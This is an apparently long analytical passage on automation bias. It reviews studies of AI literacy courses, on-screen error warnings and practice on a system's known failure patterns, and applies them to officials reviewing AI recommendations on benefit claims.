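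All the options were defensible, so the 86% measures influence and does not show that participants made mistakes. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. An agent can therefore prevent many errors while making most of the decisions meant for the expert.

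On 77% of the decisions in the study, according to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Of the participants who had already taken the opposite side, 60% switched after the agent disagreed. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than participants whose position the agent supported. Taking a position first evidently doesn't prevent the agent from changing people's minds, though some may have switched because its argument was good.

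Participants also rarely looked for alternatives. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about other options, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest agents could make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, but they did not test either change.

The results suggest a problem with the last step of the procedure, recording the reasons for a decision. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A supervisor at the benefit office could be unable to tell whether an official had thought of the argument in a well-argued note or copied it. Asking officials to note their view before and after seeing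 the recommendation would at least show when it changed.

When everyone in an office uses the same system, it can also push them all towards the same judgment. KIberblick reports that without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a benefit system similarly favours a strict reading of "good reason", 20 officials who use it may all move towards that reading, and their agreement will look like 20 independent judgments.

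The study had only one task, used synthetic data and gave the agent explicit instructions to take a side. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject of the analysis, and almost a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. Benefit officials who know their rules well might resist the agent more, but according to IT之家, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced its influence.

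### Answering smaller questions

Judging a whole claim before seeing the system's answer takes a lot of time, so the official could save time by answering only one or two smaller questions first. Some experts already divide up AI-assisted work to check it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

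In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of helping people answer difficult questions. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and focused on the questions where it was least confident. People working alone got 28.4% of these right, and the model alone got 37.7%.

In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, but mostly because they adopted correct answers. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller improvement was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to choose the model's first suggestion even when its second was correct. Step five may therefore require officials to think of their own alternative, since they could easily ignore one supplied by the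 system.

In the other condition, the model divided each question into about nine smaller ones. People answered those where its confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers. Accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below that of people working alone, but results differed widely between tasks. The table uses the most common answer to each question, so people's overall accuracy is somewhat higher there.

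| Task | Questions | People alone | Smaller questions | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding facts by searching | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Understanding a long text | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

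Human judgment probably contributed almost nothing to the gain on long texts. People received only 0.5% of the smaller questions in that task, and the result matched what the model achieved alone. The fact-searching task is more promising. People answered nearly half of its smaller questions, and the combination did better than either people or the model alone. But the task had only 20 questions, so one answer changes the result by five percentage points.

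The deception tasks failed because the model generated questions about the wrong things. For a conversation about gardening, for example, it generated questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. People could therefore answer every smaller question well without contributing to the decision.

It is also unclear whether participants answered without seeing the AI's answers. According to the paper's methods section, they saw the model's proposed answers to the smaller questions, but according to its results section, they didn't. The participants were all members of the public, not experts, and the model wrote the final answer. The experiment therefore supports the idea only weakly.

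If the benefit office tries this approach, it should write the smaller questions itself. The official would answer "What date did the job end?" and "What reason did the employer give?" correctly from the form and still refuse the warehouse worker's claim. The list should also include "Does any document contradict the employer's reason?", because the official has to open the rest of the file to answer it.

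## Courses and warnings about AI errors in general

Many organisations start by sending staff on a course about how AI systems work and go wrong, or by showing an on-screen warning that the system makes mistakes. These measures are more general than a procedure for judging each recommendation, and they are easy to arrange because the same course or warning suits almost any system. A course also helps an office meet the EU's AI literacy duty. But a benefit official won't learn from either which claims the system gets wrong.

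### What a course contains

AI literacy courses vary in what they cover. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite a review that divides AI literacy into understanding AI systems, using them, evaluating them critically, and ethics. They also cite a definition written for large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that adds prompting and creative uses. Of these topics, only critical evaluation is directly about catching errors.

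Researchers in Pakistan have run two trials with doctors who had completed a 20-hour programme on what language models can do, prompt engineering (wording requests to get useful answers) and critical evaluation of the output. According to LUMS, the Lahore university behind the trials, the doctors also learned to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. The registry entry for one trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required hands-on practice in prompting and in evaluating content, although it set the minimum at 10 hours.

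A benefit official who knows that a language model produces plausible text, whether or not it is true, should be less impressed by a fluent draft that cites the wrong law. Lessons on prompting would be of little use to an official who never writes prompts and only receives a recommendation with each claim. Training also takes time away from reviewing. At 20 minutes per claim, an official could review 60 claims in the 20 hours spent on training.

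### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken the course. The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult their normal reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and of a kind that trained doctors should be able to identify.

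According to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points towards the main score for naming plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing sensible next steps. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
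| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the best diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half the cases in the second group came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 23 points and the diagnosis score by about 29 on the cases they affected. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The advice can't have misled the rest, so the loss among those who read it was probably larger.

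So 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong recommendations. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. The trained doctors lost 14 points. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the course halved the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. Finding out would take four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each split between AI advice with planted errors and advice without them. Nobody in the trial worked without AI either, so the results don't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have with no AI advice.

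The benefit office could avoid this gap at almost no cost by staggering its course. If half the officials, chosen at random, take the course in March and the rest take it in May, testing everyone in April would compare trained officials with untrained ones. Qazi's team has continued to study only trained doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for example, is a trial of a behavioural nudge with 72 of them.

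### What trained doctors gain from AI

The same group had already tested whether trained doctors do better with a language model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the researchers randomly assigned 60 doctors to work with or without one, and 58 finished. Those without it could use any other resource, including PubMed and Google with its AI summaries turned off, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

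Again, everyone had taken the course, so this trial measures the value of the model to trained doctors and does not directly measure the value of training. The closest comparison with untrained doctors is an earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave its doctors no such course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that trial's results for 50 doctors. In the table, the Pakistani scores are means and the American scores are medians, and the scores for the model alone come from adding the reported differences.

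| | Pakistan, trained doctors | United States, no course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors without the model | 42.6% | 74% |
| Doctors with the model | 71.4% | 76% |
| Model alone | about 83% | about 90% |

The Pakistani doctors closed about 70% of the gap between their unaided score and the model's. The American doctors closed about an eighth of theirs, a two-point gain that was not statistically significant. The course may well have helped, but the doctors also differed in country, experience and starting level, and they had 75 minutes in one trial and 60 in the other. Scores also vary a lot between trials for reasons other than training. Trained doctors with unaltered ChatGPT-4o scored 71.4% in Qazi's access trial and 84.9% in the planted-error trial, a bigger difference than many courses could be expected to produce.

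Even if the course caused the difference, the comparison would not show that it improved the doctors' judgment. A doctor who copied every answer from the model would match its score. We would expect a large gain from a good model whether doctors used it skilfully or deferred to it, and only tests with wrong recommendations can separate the two.

### A short lesson that made students reject more

Puppart and Aru did have an untrained group. They randomly gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school one of two texts about ChatGPT. The control text introduced the chatbot and its strengths. The longer text also covered how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, its limitations and risks, and tips for using it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

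They then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with a real answer from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. Students first decided whether to use the answer. Those who declined chose one of four other answers.

| | Control text (17 students) | AI literacy text (19 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted wrong recommendations (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right recommendations (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

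The lesson nearly doubled the false override rate, a statistically significant rise in under-reliance. Over-reliance fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the lesson may have done little to improve the catch rate.

With so few students, the reported averages are compatible with any effect on over-reliance from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall by seven points, and the sample is too small to show that this fall differs in size from the 18-point rise in under-reliance. A general reluctance to accept ChatGPT's answers would fit the data quite well.

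Students who spent longer on their first decision accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that fast thinking causes over-reliance. But they also rejected more correct recommendations, so they may just have been more likely to reject any recommendation, right or wrong.

Across both groups, students rejected 69 of the 144 wrong recommendations they saw, but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among four options would give 25%. Most students who rejected a wrong answer evidently hadn't worked out the right one, although the puzzles came from a competition for pupils about five years younger.

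Students who read the longer text did feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so feedback forms at the end of a course would have made it look successful.

Other short interventions have done better. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, by Chiang and Yin, a short text reduced over-reliance by warning that the AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Unlike a list of ChatGPT's famous mistakes, that warning indicates when to be suspicious. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school students handled a language model's answers in a science task, at least in the short term. The paper argues for teaching practical skills along with facts about AI, and for measuring what students do as well as what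 they report.

### A lecture followed by a case

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture with practice for 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started their hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again.

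The chatbot helped on average. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The weakest students gained most.

The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy rose and those whose accuracy fell both reported more influence than those whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had helped or hurt their accuracy. So asking officials whether the system influenced them would be a poor way to find its mistakes.

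Every student heard the lecture, so the pilot can't show what the lecture contributed. Some students might also have improved their ranking on a second attempt without any AI. The design is still useful for teaching, because each student has a record of what they thought before and after using the chatbot. Hayden and colleagues recommend following the case with a discussion led by teachers, who can show a student the correct diagnosis that the student gave up because of the chatbot.

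### Warnings on the screen

A warning takes seconds to read, so even a small benefit could justify it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. Participants looked at images of tissue containing dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. A majority of one colour meant disease, and a majority of the other meant health.

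A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images. It was right on 50 and wrong on 10, which all had the same 60:40 split between the colours. The researchers then switched the AI off and had participants classify 25 more images alone, to test whether people had picked up the AI's mistake and would keep making it.

The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the 198 online participants are averages across two versions of the task.

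| Participants | What they read about errors | Wrong answers with the AI on | Wrong answers after it was off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 175 students | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 198 people online | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 243 people online | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
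| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Among the students, those told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer than half as many errors as those told nothing. The difference was significant only in the second half of the AI stage, by which time those who were told nothing had begun to follow the AI more. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other. This leaves only weak support for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that developers should emphasise a system's error rate over its accuracy, though developers lose nothing by doing so.

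Knowing the error rate did not protect people from following wrong recommendations. The students who had been told nothing gave the most accurate estimate when asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong (22%, against a true figure of 17%), yet they followed its wrong recommendations most often. A benefit official may likewise know that the system errs on one claim in ten without knowing whether it has erred on the claim under review.

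The general warning told people, without giving figures, that AI systems can be biased or make wrong recommendations. It cut errors from about 30% to 17% in one experiment but made almost no difference in the next, where errors fell from 35% to 32%. The average reduction across the two experiments, about eight percentage points, is perhaps the best guess at the effect of such a warning in this task.

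In the last experiment, people who saw the AI's recommendations made errors on about a third of these images, whether or not they had been warned. People who never saw the recommendations misclassified only 4%. Nearly everyone could do the task, and most of them noticed that the AI made mistakes. Over all 60 images, people with the AI made roughly twice as many errors as people without it.

Vicente and Matute found more benefit from the warning after the AI was turned off. The unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence for the warning. Warnings also did not significantly reduce the AI's influence on images split equally between the colours, which have no right answer. Officials who had used a system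 that was too quick to find resignations might carry that tendency into doubtful claims even after the office had replaced the system.

A warning can also do harm if it overstates the risk. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

### Scepticism and discrimination

A course or warning can make reviewers more sceptical, so they reject more recommendations, both right and wrong. It can also improve their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell the two apart. Both effects raise the catch rate, but scepticism also raises the false override rate.

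The difference matters a lot when most recommendations are right. If the benefit system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, an official whose rejection rate rises by ten percentage points for both right and wrong recommendations will catch 10 more errors but overturn 90 more correct recommendations.

Applying the changes in the two studies' rates to those 1,000 claims gives a rough comparison. Vicente and Matute's false override rates are averages of the errors on images where the AI was right.

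| Lesson or warning | Extra errors caught | Extra correct recommendations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI literacy text, Estonian students | 7 | 160 |
| "20% wrong", university students | 16 | 5 |
| General warning, 198 people online | 13 | 3 |
| General warning, 243 people online | 3 | 4 |

Each figure is very uncertain, and the AI was wrong far more often in the puzzles than it would be in the office. Even so, the contrast between the puzzles and the tissue images is large, probably because people could check the images by looking at them. A warning that made them look again usually led them to the right answer, and they rarely rejected sound advice. The students who doubted ChatGPT had to solve a puzzle to find out whether they were right, and most didn't solve it.

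General training may therefore help officials most with claims they could already decide correctly if they read the file. It doesn't teach them the benefit rules, and it gives little guidance on where to look for errors. Learning that AI makes mistakes gives an official no more reason to doubt the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim than to doubt a correct refusal in the next file.

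## Practising on a system's known errors

Other training shows reviewers where one particular system fails and lets them practise on examples, with feedback, before they start work. Researchers tried this in simulated control rooms long before anyone tried it with language models.

### Trainees who had seen the aid fail

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated technical process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and advised on repairs. The training exposed participants to rare failures of the aid. The researchers then recorded how much information participants looked up to verify each diagnosis, and whether they followed the aid when it was wrong.

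People who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, and those who followed wrong advice tended to have checked less. But Bahner and colleagues warn that exposure might not remove complacency completely, and some people still made commission errors, meaning they followed wrong advice. According to Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, between 20% and 75% of participants in this experiment and two similar ones followed a wrong diagnosis.

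In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's life support system with a diagnostic aid. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test after training, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

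| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, the other students had caught up, presumably because the first miss had taught them the same lesson. A benefit office can't count on its staff learning this way at work. A missed fault on the spacecraft eventually pushed the readings out of range, but a wrongly refused claimant may go away without the office discovering its mistake.

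The practice did not reduce commission errors, because the students had practised only on missed faults and never on false diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who practised on false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more while the aid was silent. An office that wants officials to catch both wrong refusals and missing wages therefore needs practice cases of both kinds.

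### Choosing examples by algorithm

In these simulators, the researchers decided how the aid would fail. With a real AI system, someone has to find out where it fails and choose examples that make the pattern clear. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses the examples. It assumes that people apply what they learn from an example to similar cases and otherwise follow their old habits. At each step, it picks the example that should prevent the most remaining errors. If people generalise exactly as assumed, the chosen examples achieve at least 63% of the improvement that the best possible set would.

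Real people generalised less well. Fifty online participants practised on nine questions about Wikipedia passages, with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each question they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, and wrote down a rule for when the AI was right. Only 25 worked out the right rules. The others wrote something irrelevant, or a rule that was too narrow or too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good only at musicians.

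On 15 new questions, the trained group scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and an untrained group scored 57.6, so there was no overall gain. The comparison put the trained group at a disadvantage because they had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it, while the untrained group could see it. Participants who had worked out the right rules scored 62.8, and those who hadn't scored 53.5. The rules may have helped, but people who are good at finding rules may also be good at answering questions.

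Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had software write the rules. The method works as follows:

1. People do the task with and without the AI. This shows who does better on each case and when people already use the AI's answer.
2. Software turns each case into a point in a mathematical space where similar cases lie close together.
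3. An algorithm looks for groups of neighbouring cases where people would make fewer errors if they changed their habits, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it. It aims for groups that are neither tiny nor huge, and in which the same advice suits most cases.
4. A language model describes each group after seeing 15 cases from inside it and 5 from outside. The software then finds an outside case that fits the description and an inside case that doesn't, and the model tries again.
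5. The learner decides a case from the group and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the advice, more examples and how well people and the AI do on such cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In one example, the group consisted of pictures of empty motorways at night. The model's first description left out that the roads were empty. The model corrected its description after being given a picture of a busy city street at night, which did not belong in the group.

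Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. During the test, some participants also saw on-screen advice about whether to use the AI's answer.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
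| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback without descriptions | 80.4% | – |
| People with AI, after lessons and with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, no lessons but advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, but made no difference on the exam questions. It's unclear how much the descriptions contributed. People given only practice and feedback, with examples from a different algorithm, reached 80.4% accuracy, and the gap of about two points between them and people given the full lessons could easily be due to chance. An office without the data or staff for such an algorithm might get much of the benefit by having reviewers practise on well-chosen old claims with prompt feedback.

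### When knowing about an error helps

Even a correct description of the AI's weakness helps only if the reviewer can act on it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) appears to report the experiment behind the fake-review and bird results that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The 225 participants had to spot fake hotel reviews or classify satellite images or birds. Some had help from a simulated AI, and some of those also saw a note whenever a case belonged to one of two groups on which the AI did badly. The note gave the AI's accuracy on that group or named the two classes it tended to confuse. It appeared during the task, so the experiment did not test training beforehand.

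People with the AI and the notes did significantly better than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people without AI were already about 90% accurate. Adding the notes to the AI did not significantly raise people's overall accuracy in any of the tasks.

The notes did help with one pair of woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without AI, did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when they were told in a note that the AI confused the two. For hotel reviews, the notes did not improve accuracy on the groups they described. Participants could not tell on their own which reviews were fake, so they had little basis for correcting the AI. In one group of reviews, the AI was right only 20% of the time, so participants could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Evidently, being told "the model is 20%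 accurate" did not prompt them to do that, and an explicit instruction might have worked better.

The exam questions may have failed for a similar reason. People answered only 53% correctly without AI, so someone who rightly distrusted its answer often had no better one. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated this null result in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. In their own user study, teaching people a language model's failure patterns made them better at predicting when it would fail, but did not detectably improve the joint accuracy of people and AI.

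Stringham and colleagues propose that the ability to predict failures is the better measure of such teaching. This ability shows whether a lesson has worked, but claimants benefit only if decisions improve, so the benefit office should measure both predictions and decisions. If officials can predict the system's errors but still decide those claims wrongly, they need more practice with the benefit rules.

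Stringham and colleagues also suggest two measures for deciding which patterns to teach. Coverage is the pattern's share of all the system's errors. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among the problems that fit the pattern. They set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, so the system is wrong on at least a third of those problems. On a set of school maths problems, five skills met this minimum for GPT-3.5 and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2%, so learning that pattern would give a reviewer no guidance on the other 89% of errors.

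Automatic methods for finding error patterns gave mixed results, and the method from the 2023 experiment did not accurately recover the known patterns. Stringham and colleagues had found those patterns by counting errors under labels the problems already had, such as the skill each one tested. A benefit office could do the same with labels such as type of income or reason for leaving.

### A lesson on irregular income

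Suppose the benefit office runs its system on 1,000 old claims and finds 100 errors. Eighty of the claimants have irregular earnings, and the system gets 32 of those claims wrong. The pattern's coverage is therefore 32% and its error ratio is 32/48, or about 0.67, which is high enough to make the pattern worth teaching.

Staff look through the 32 files and find the cause. The office's rules refuse a claim if income averages more than €900 a month over the last three months, but the system treats the latest payslip as the claimant's normal income. The best remedy is to repair the software. Until the supplier does that, the office teaches its officials to look out for the mistake, using cases like these:

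| Claimant | Last three months' pay, oldest first | System recommends | Right decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event caterer | €450, €300, €1,500 | Refuse | Pay (average €750) |
| Freelance translator | €1,600, €1,200, €500 | Pay | Refuse (average €1,100) |
| Delivery driver | €1,100, €1,000, €1,050 | Refuse | Refuse (average €1,050) |
| Shop assistant on fixed hours, with back pay in the last month | €700, €700, €1,000 | Refuse | Pay (average €800) |

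The official starts with the caterer's claim, sees the recommendation and decides. If they refuse the claim, the feedback reads: "The right decision was to pay. The system treated June's €1,500 as normal monthly income, but the three-month average is €750. It makes this kind of mistake on about 40% of claims with irregular earnings. Add up all three payslips before you accept its figure."

The official then writes the rule in their own words and a trainer checks it. The rule should be narrower than "don't trust the system on income" but broader than "check caterers". The translator's case shows that the same fault can lead to a wrong payment. The driver's case is just as important, because an official who has learned to reject every recommendation about irregular work will get it wrong. The shop assistant's case is the hardest, because nothing about the job suggests irregular pay.

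The feedback requires a calculation because people can open the right document and still miss the error. In the experiment with missed faults, about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to disprove it. Reichenbach and colleagues found the same in 5 of 11 people who followed a false diagnosis, and 4 of those 5 apparently hadn't taken in what they saw.

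The test uses 40 old claims that the staff did not use to find the pattern or build the lesson, and gives no feedback until the end:

- 8 claims with irregular earnings where the recommendation is wrong
- 12 claims with irregular earnings where it is right
- 16 ordinary claims where it is right
- 4 claims where it is wrong for another reason, such as an overlooked dismissal letter.

Officials who haven't yet had the lesson take the same test. If the trained group rejects more of the first 8 recommendations than the untrained group but no more of the next 12, the lesson worked. If it rejects more of both, some of the improvement comes from general suspicion. The last 4 claims show whether the lesson made officials better or worse at noticing other errors.

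Suppose the lesson raises the catch rate on claims with irregular earnings from 40% to 75%, but also raises the false override rate on them from 5% to 15%. Officials would catch about 11 more of the 32 errors and overturn about 5 more of the 48 correct recommendations. Total errors per 1,000 claims would fall from 105 to about 99, just below the 100 that the system makes alone. A successful lesson on one pattern is therefore worth having, but it doesn't help officials catch more of the other 68 errors.

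### How to set up the practice

Practice cases need a high enough share of errors for officials to see the pattern. The spacecraft trainees faced two missed faults in ten, while 8 of the 30 recommendations in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Neither experiment compared different shares of errors. A sensible approach is to start with many errors, tell officials that this is unrealistic, and finish with a longer set in which errors are about as rare as at work. Otherwise, officials may start the job expecting the system to be wrong on a third of claims.

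Obvious errors make a pattern easy to explain, but officials would probably catch many of them anyway. The woodpecker result suggests that practice should concentrate on errors people tend to overlook but can correct once they know where to look. The caterer's claim is a good first example, but most of the later examples should be more like the shop assistant's claim.

Feedback seems to be essential. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that tried to persuade them of an answer. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and for a wrong one with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38%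 and 48%, so people had not learned which kind of assistant they had. Practice on old claims can show officials the correct answers, which they rarely learn in their daily work.

The best timing for feedback is less certain. Jones and colleagues gave it after every conversation, and Mozannar and colleagues after every practice case, while the spacecraft trainees received it after each 20-minute unit. None of these studies compared immediate with delayed feedback. Immediate feedback has an advantage in the income lesson because the official still remembers why they accepted the system's figure. A later set with feedback only at the end would be closer to real work.

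### Whether the lessons last and transfer

The main objection to this kind of training is that officials learn to spot errors the system made in the past. An update may remove the income fault and introduce another, and some errors will not fit any pattern covered in the training.

Outdated lessons can lead officials to add more errors than they catch. Suppose an update reduces the system's errors on the 80 claims with irregular earnings from 32 to 4, but officials keep rejecting 75% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones. They would catch 3 errors and add about 11, leaving about 12 where the system alone would make 4. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggests that such changes can be large. The office should therefore rerun the old claims after every update, withdraw lessons that no longer apply and tell officials what has changed. Cabrera and colleagues also suggest sending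 out new descriptions with each new model.

Evidence on transfer mostly supports the objection. Practice with faults that a diagnostic aid had missed did not help students reject a false diagnosis from the same aid. Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment also included two topics that the lessons had not covered. When trained participants let the AI answer, they scored 51 on the topics they had practised and 43 on the new ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Overall, they did about as well as untrained participants on both kinds of topic.

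An advantage of narrow learning is that distrust doesn't spread to the parts of a system that work, which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey consider desirable. By contrast, the general text about ChatGPT made Estonian students reject many more correct answers. An official who learns only to add up payslips will miss the warehouse worker's letter, but should still accept sound decisions about dismissals.

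There is less evidence on how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 engineering students use the same kind of spacecraft aid. It gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another false one. Those who had seen the early failure followed the later false diagnosis less often (4.5% against 20.4%). Among students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure also checked more throughout the two hours, looking up 97% of the necessary information compared with 92%.

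The effect on errors is less convincing over the longer session. After 5 correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had seen a failure followed the false one, compared with 6 of the 22 who hadn't. After 20, 2 students who had seen a failure followed it, compared with 3 who hadn't. The groups are too small to show that the protection faded, but the results give little reason to assume that it would last through several months of mostly correct recommendations. The students also saw the failure during the work itself, so the result may apply more to planted errors in live work than to a course beforehand.

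*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, goes further and concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In the experiments here, some people kept following wrong advice after every kind of practice, which fits that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. But the experiments also show that practice can reduce particular errors, at least for an hour or two. To learn whether the income lesson had lasted, the benefit office would have to test its officials again after a few months, using new claims and a comparison group that had not yet taken the lesson.

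## Arranging workload, incentives and screens so that reviewers can use their training

An official who has learned to add up all three payslips still needs time to do it. If accepting the system's figure takes one click, rejecting it requires a new decision, and the supervisor counts closed claims, the official has good reasons to skip adding up the payslips. The office controls these conditions, so how it sets them can support or undermine the training.

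### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables.

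Each participant checked ten figures. The researchers measured performance on the last seven, which always included four wrong figures and three right ones. They varied three other things at random.

| What varied | Effect on the last seven figures |
| --- | --- |
| The first three figures were all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Participants who marked a figure as incorrect had to enter the right one, or did not have to | With the requirement, they flagged fewer figures, missed more errors and rejected fewer right figures |
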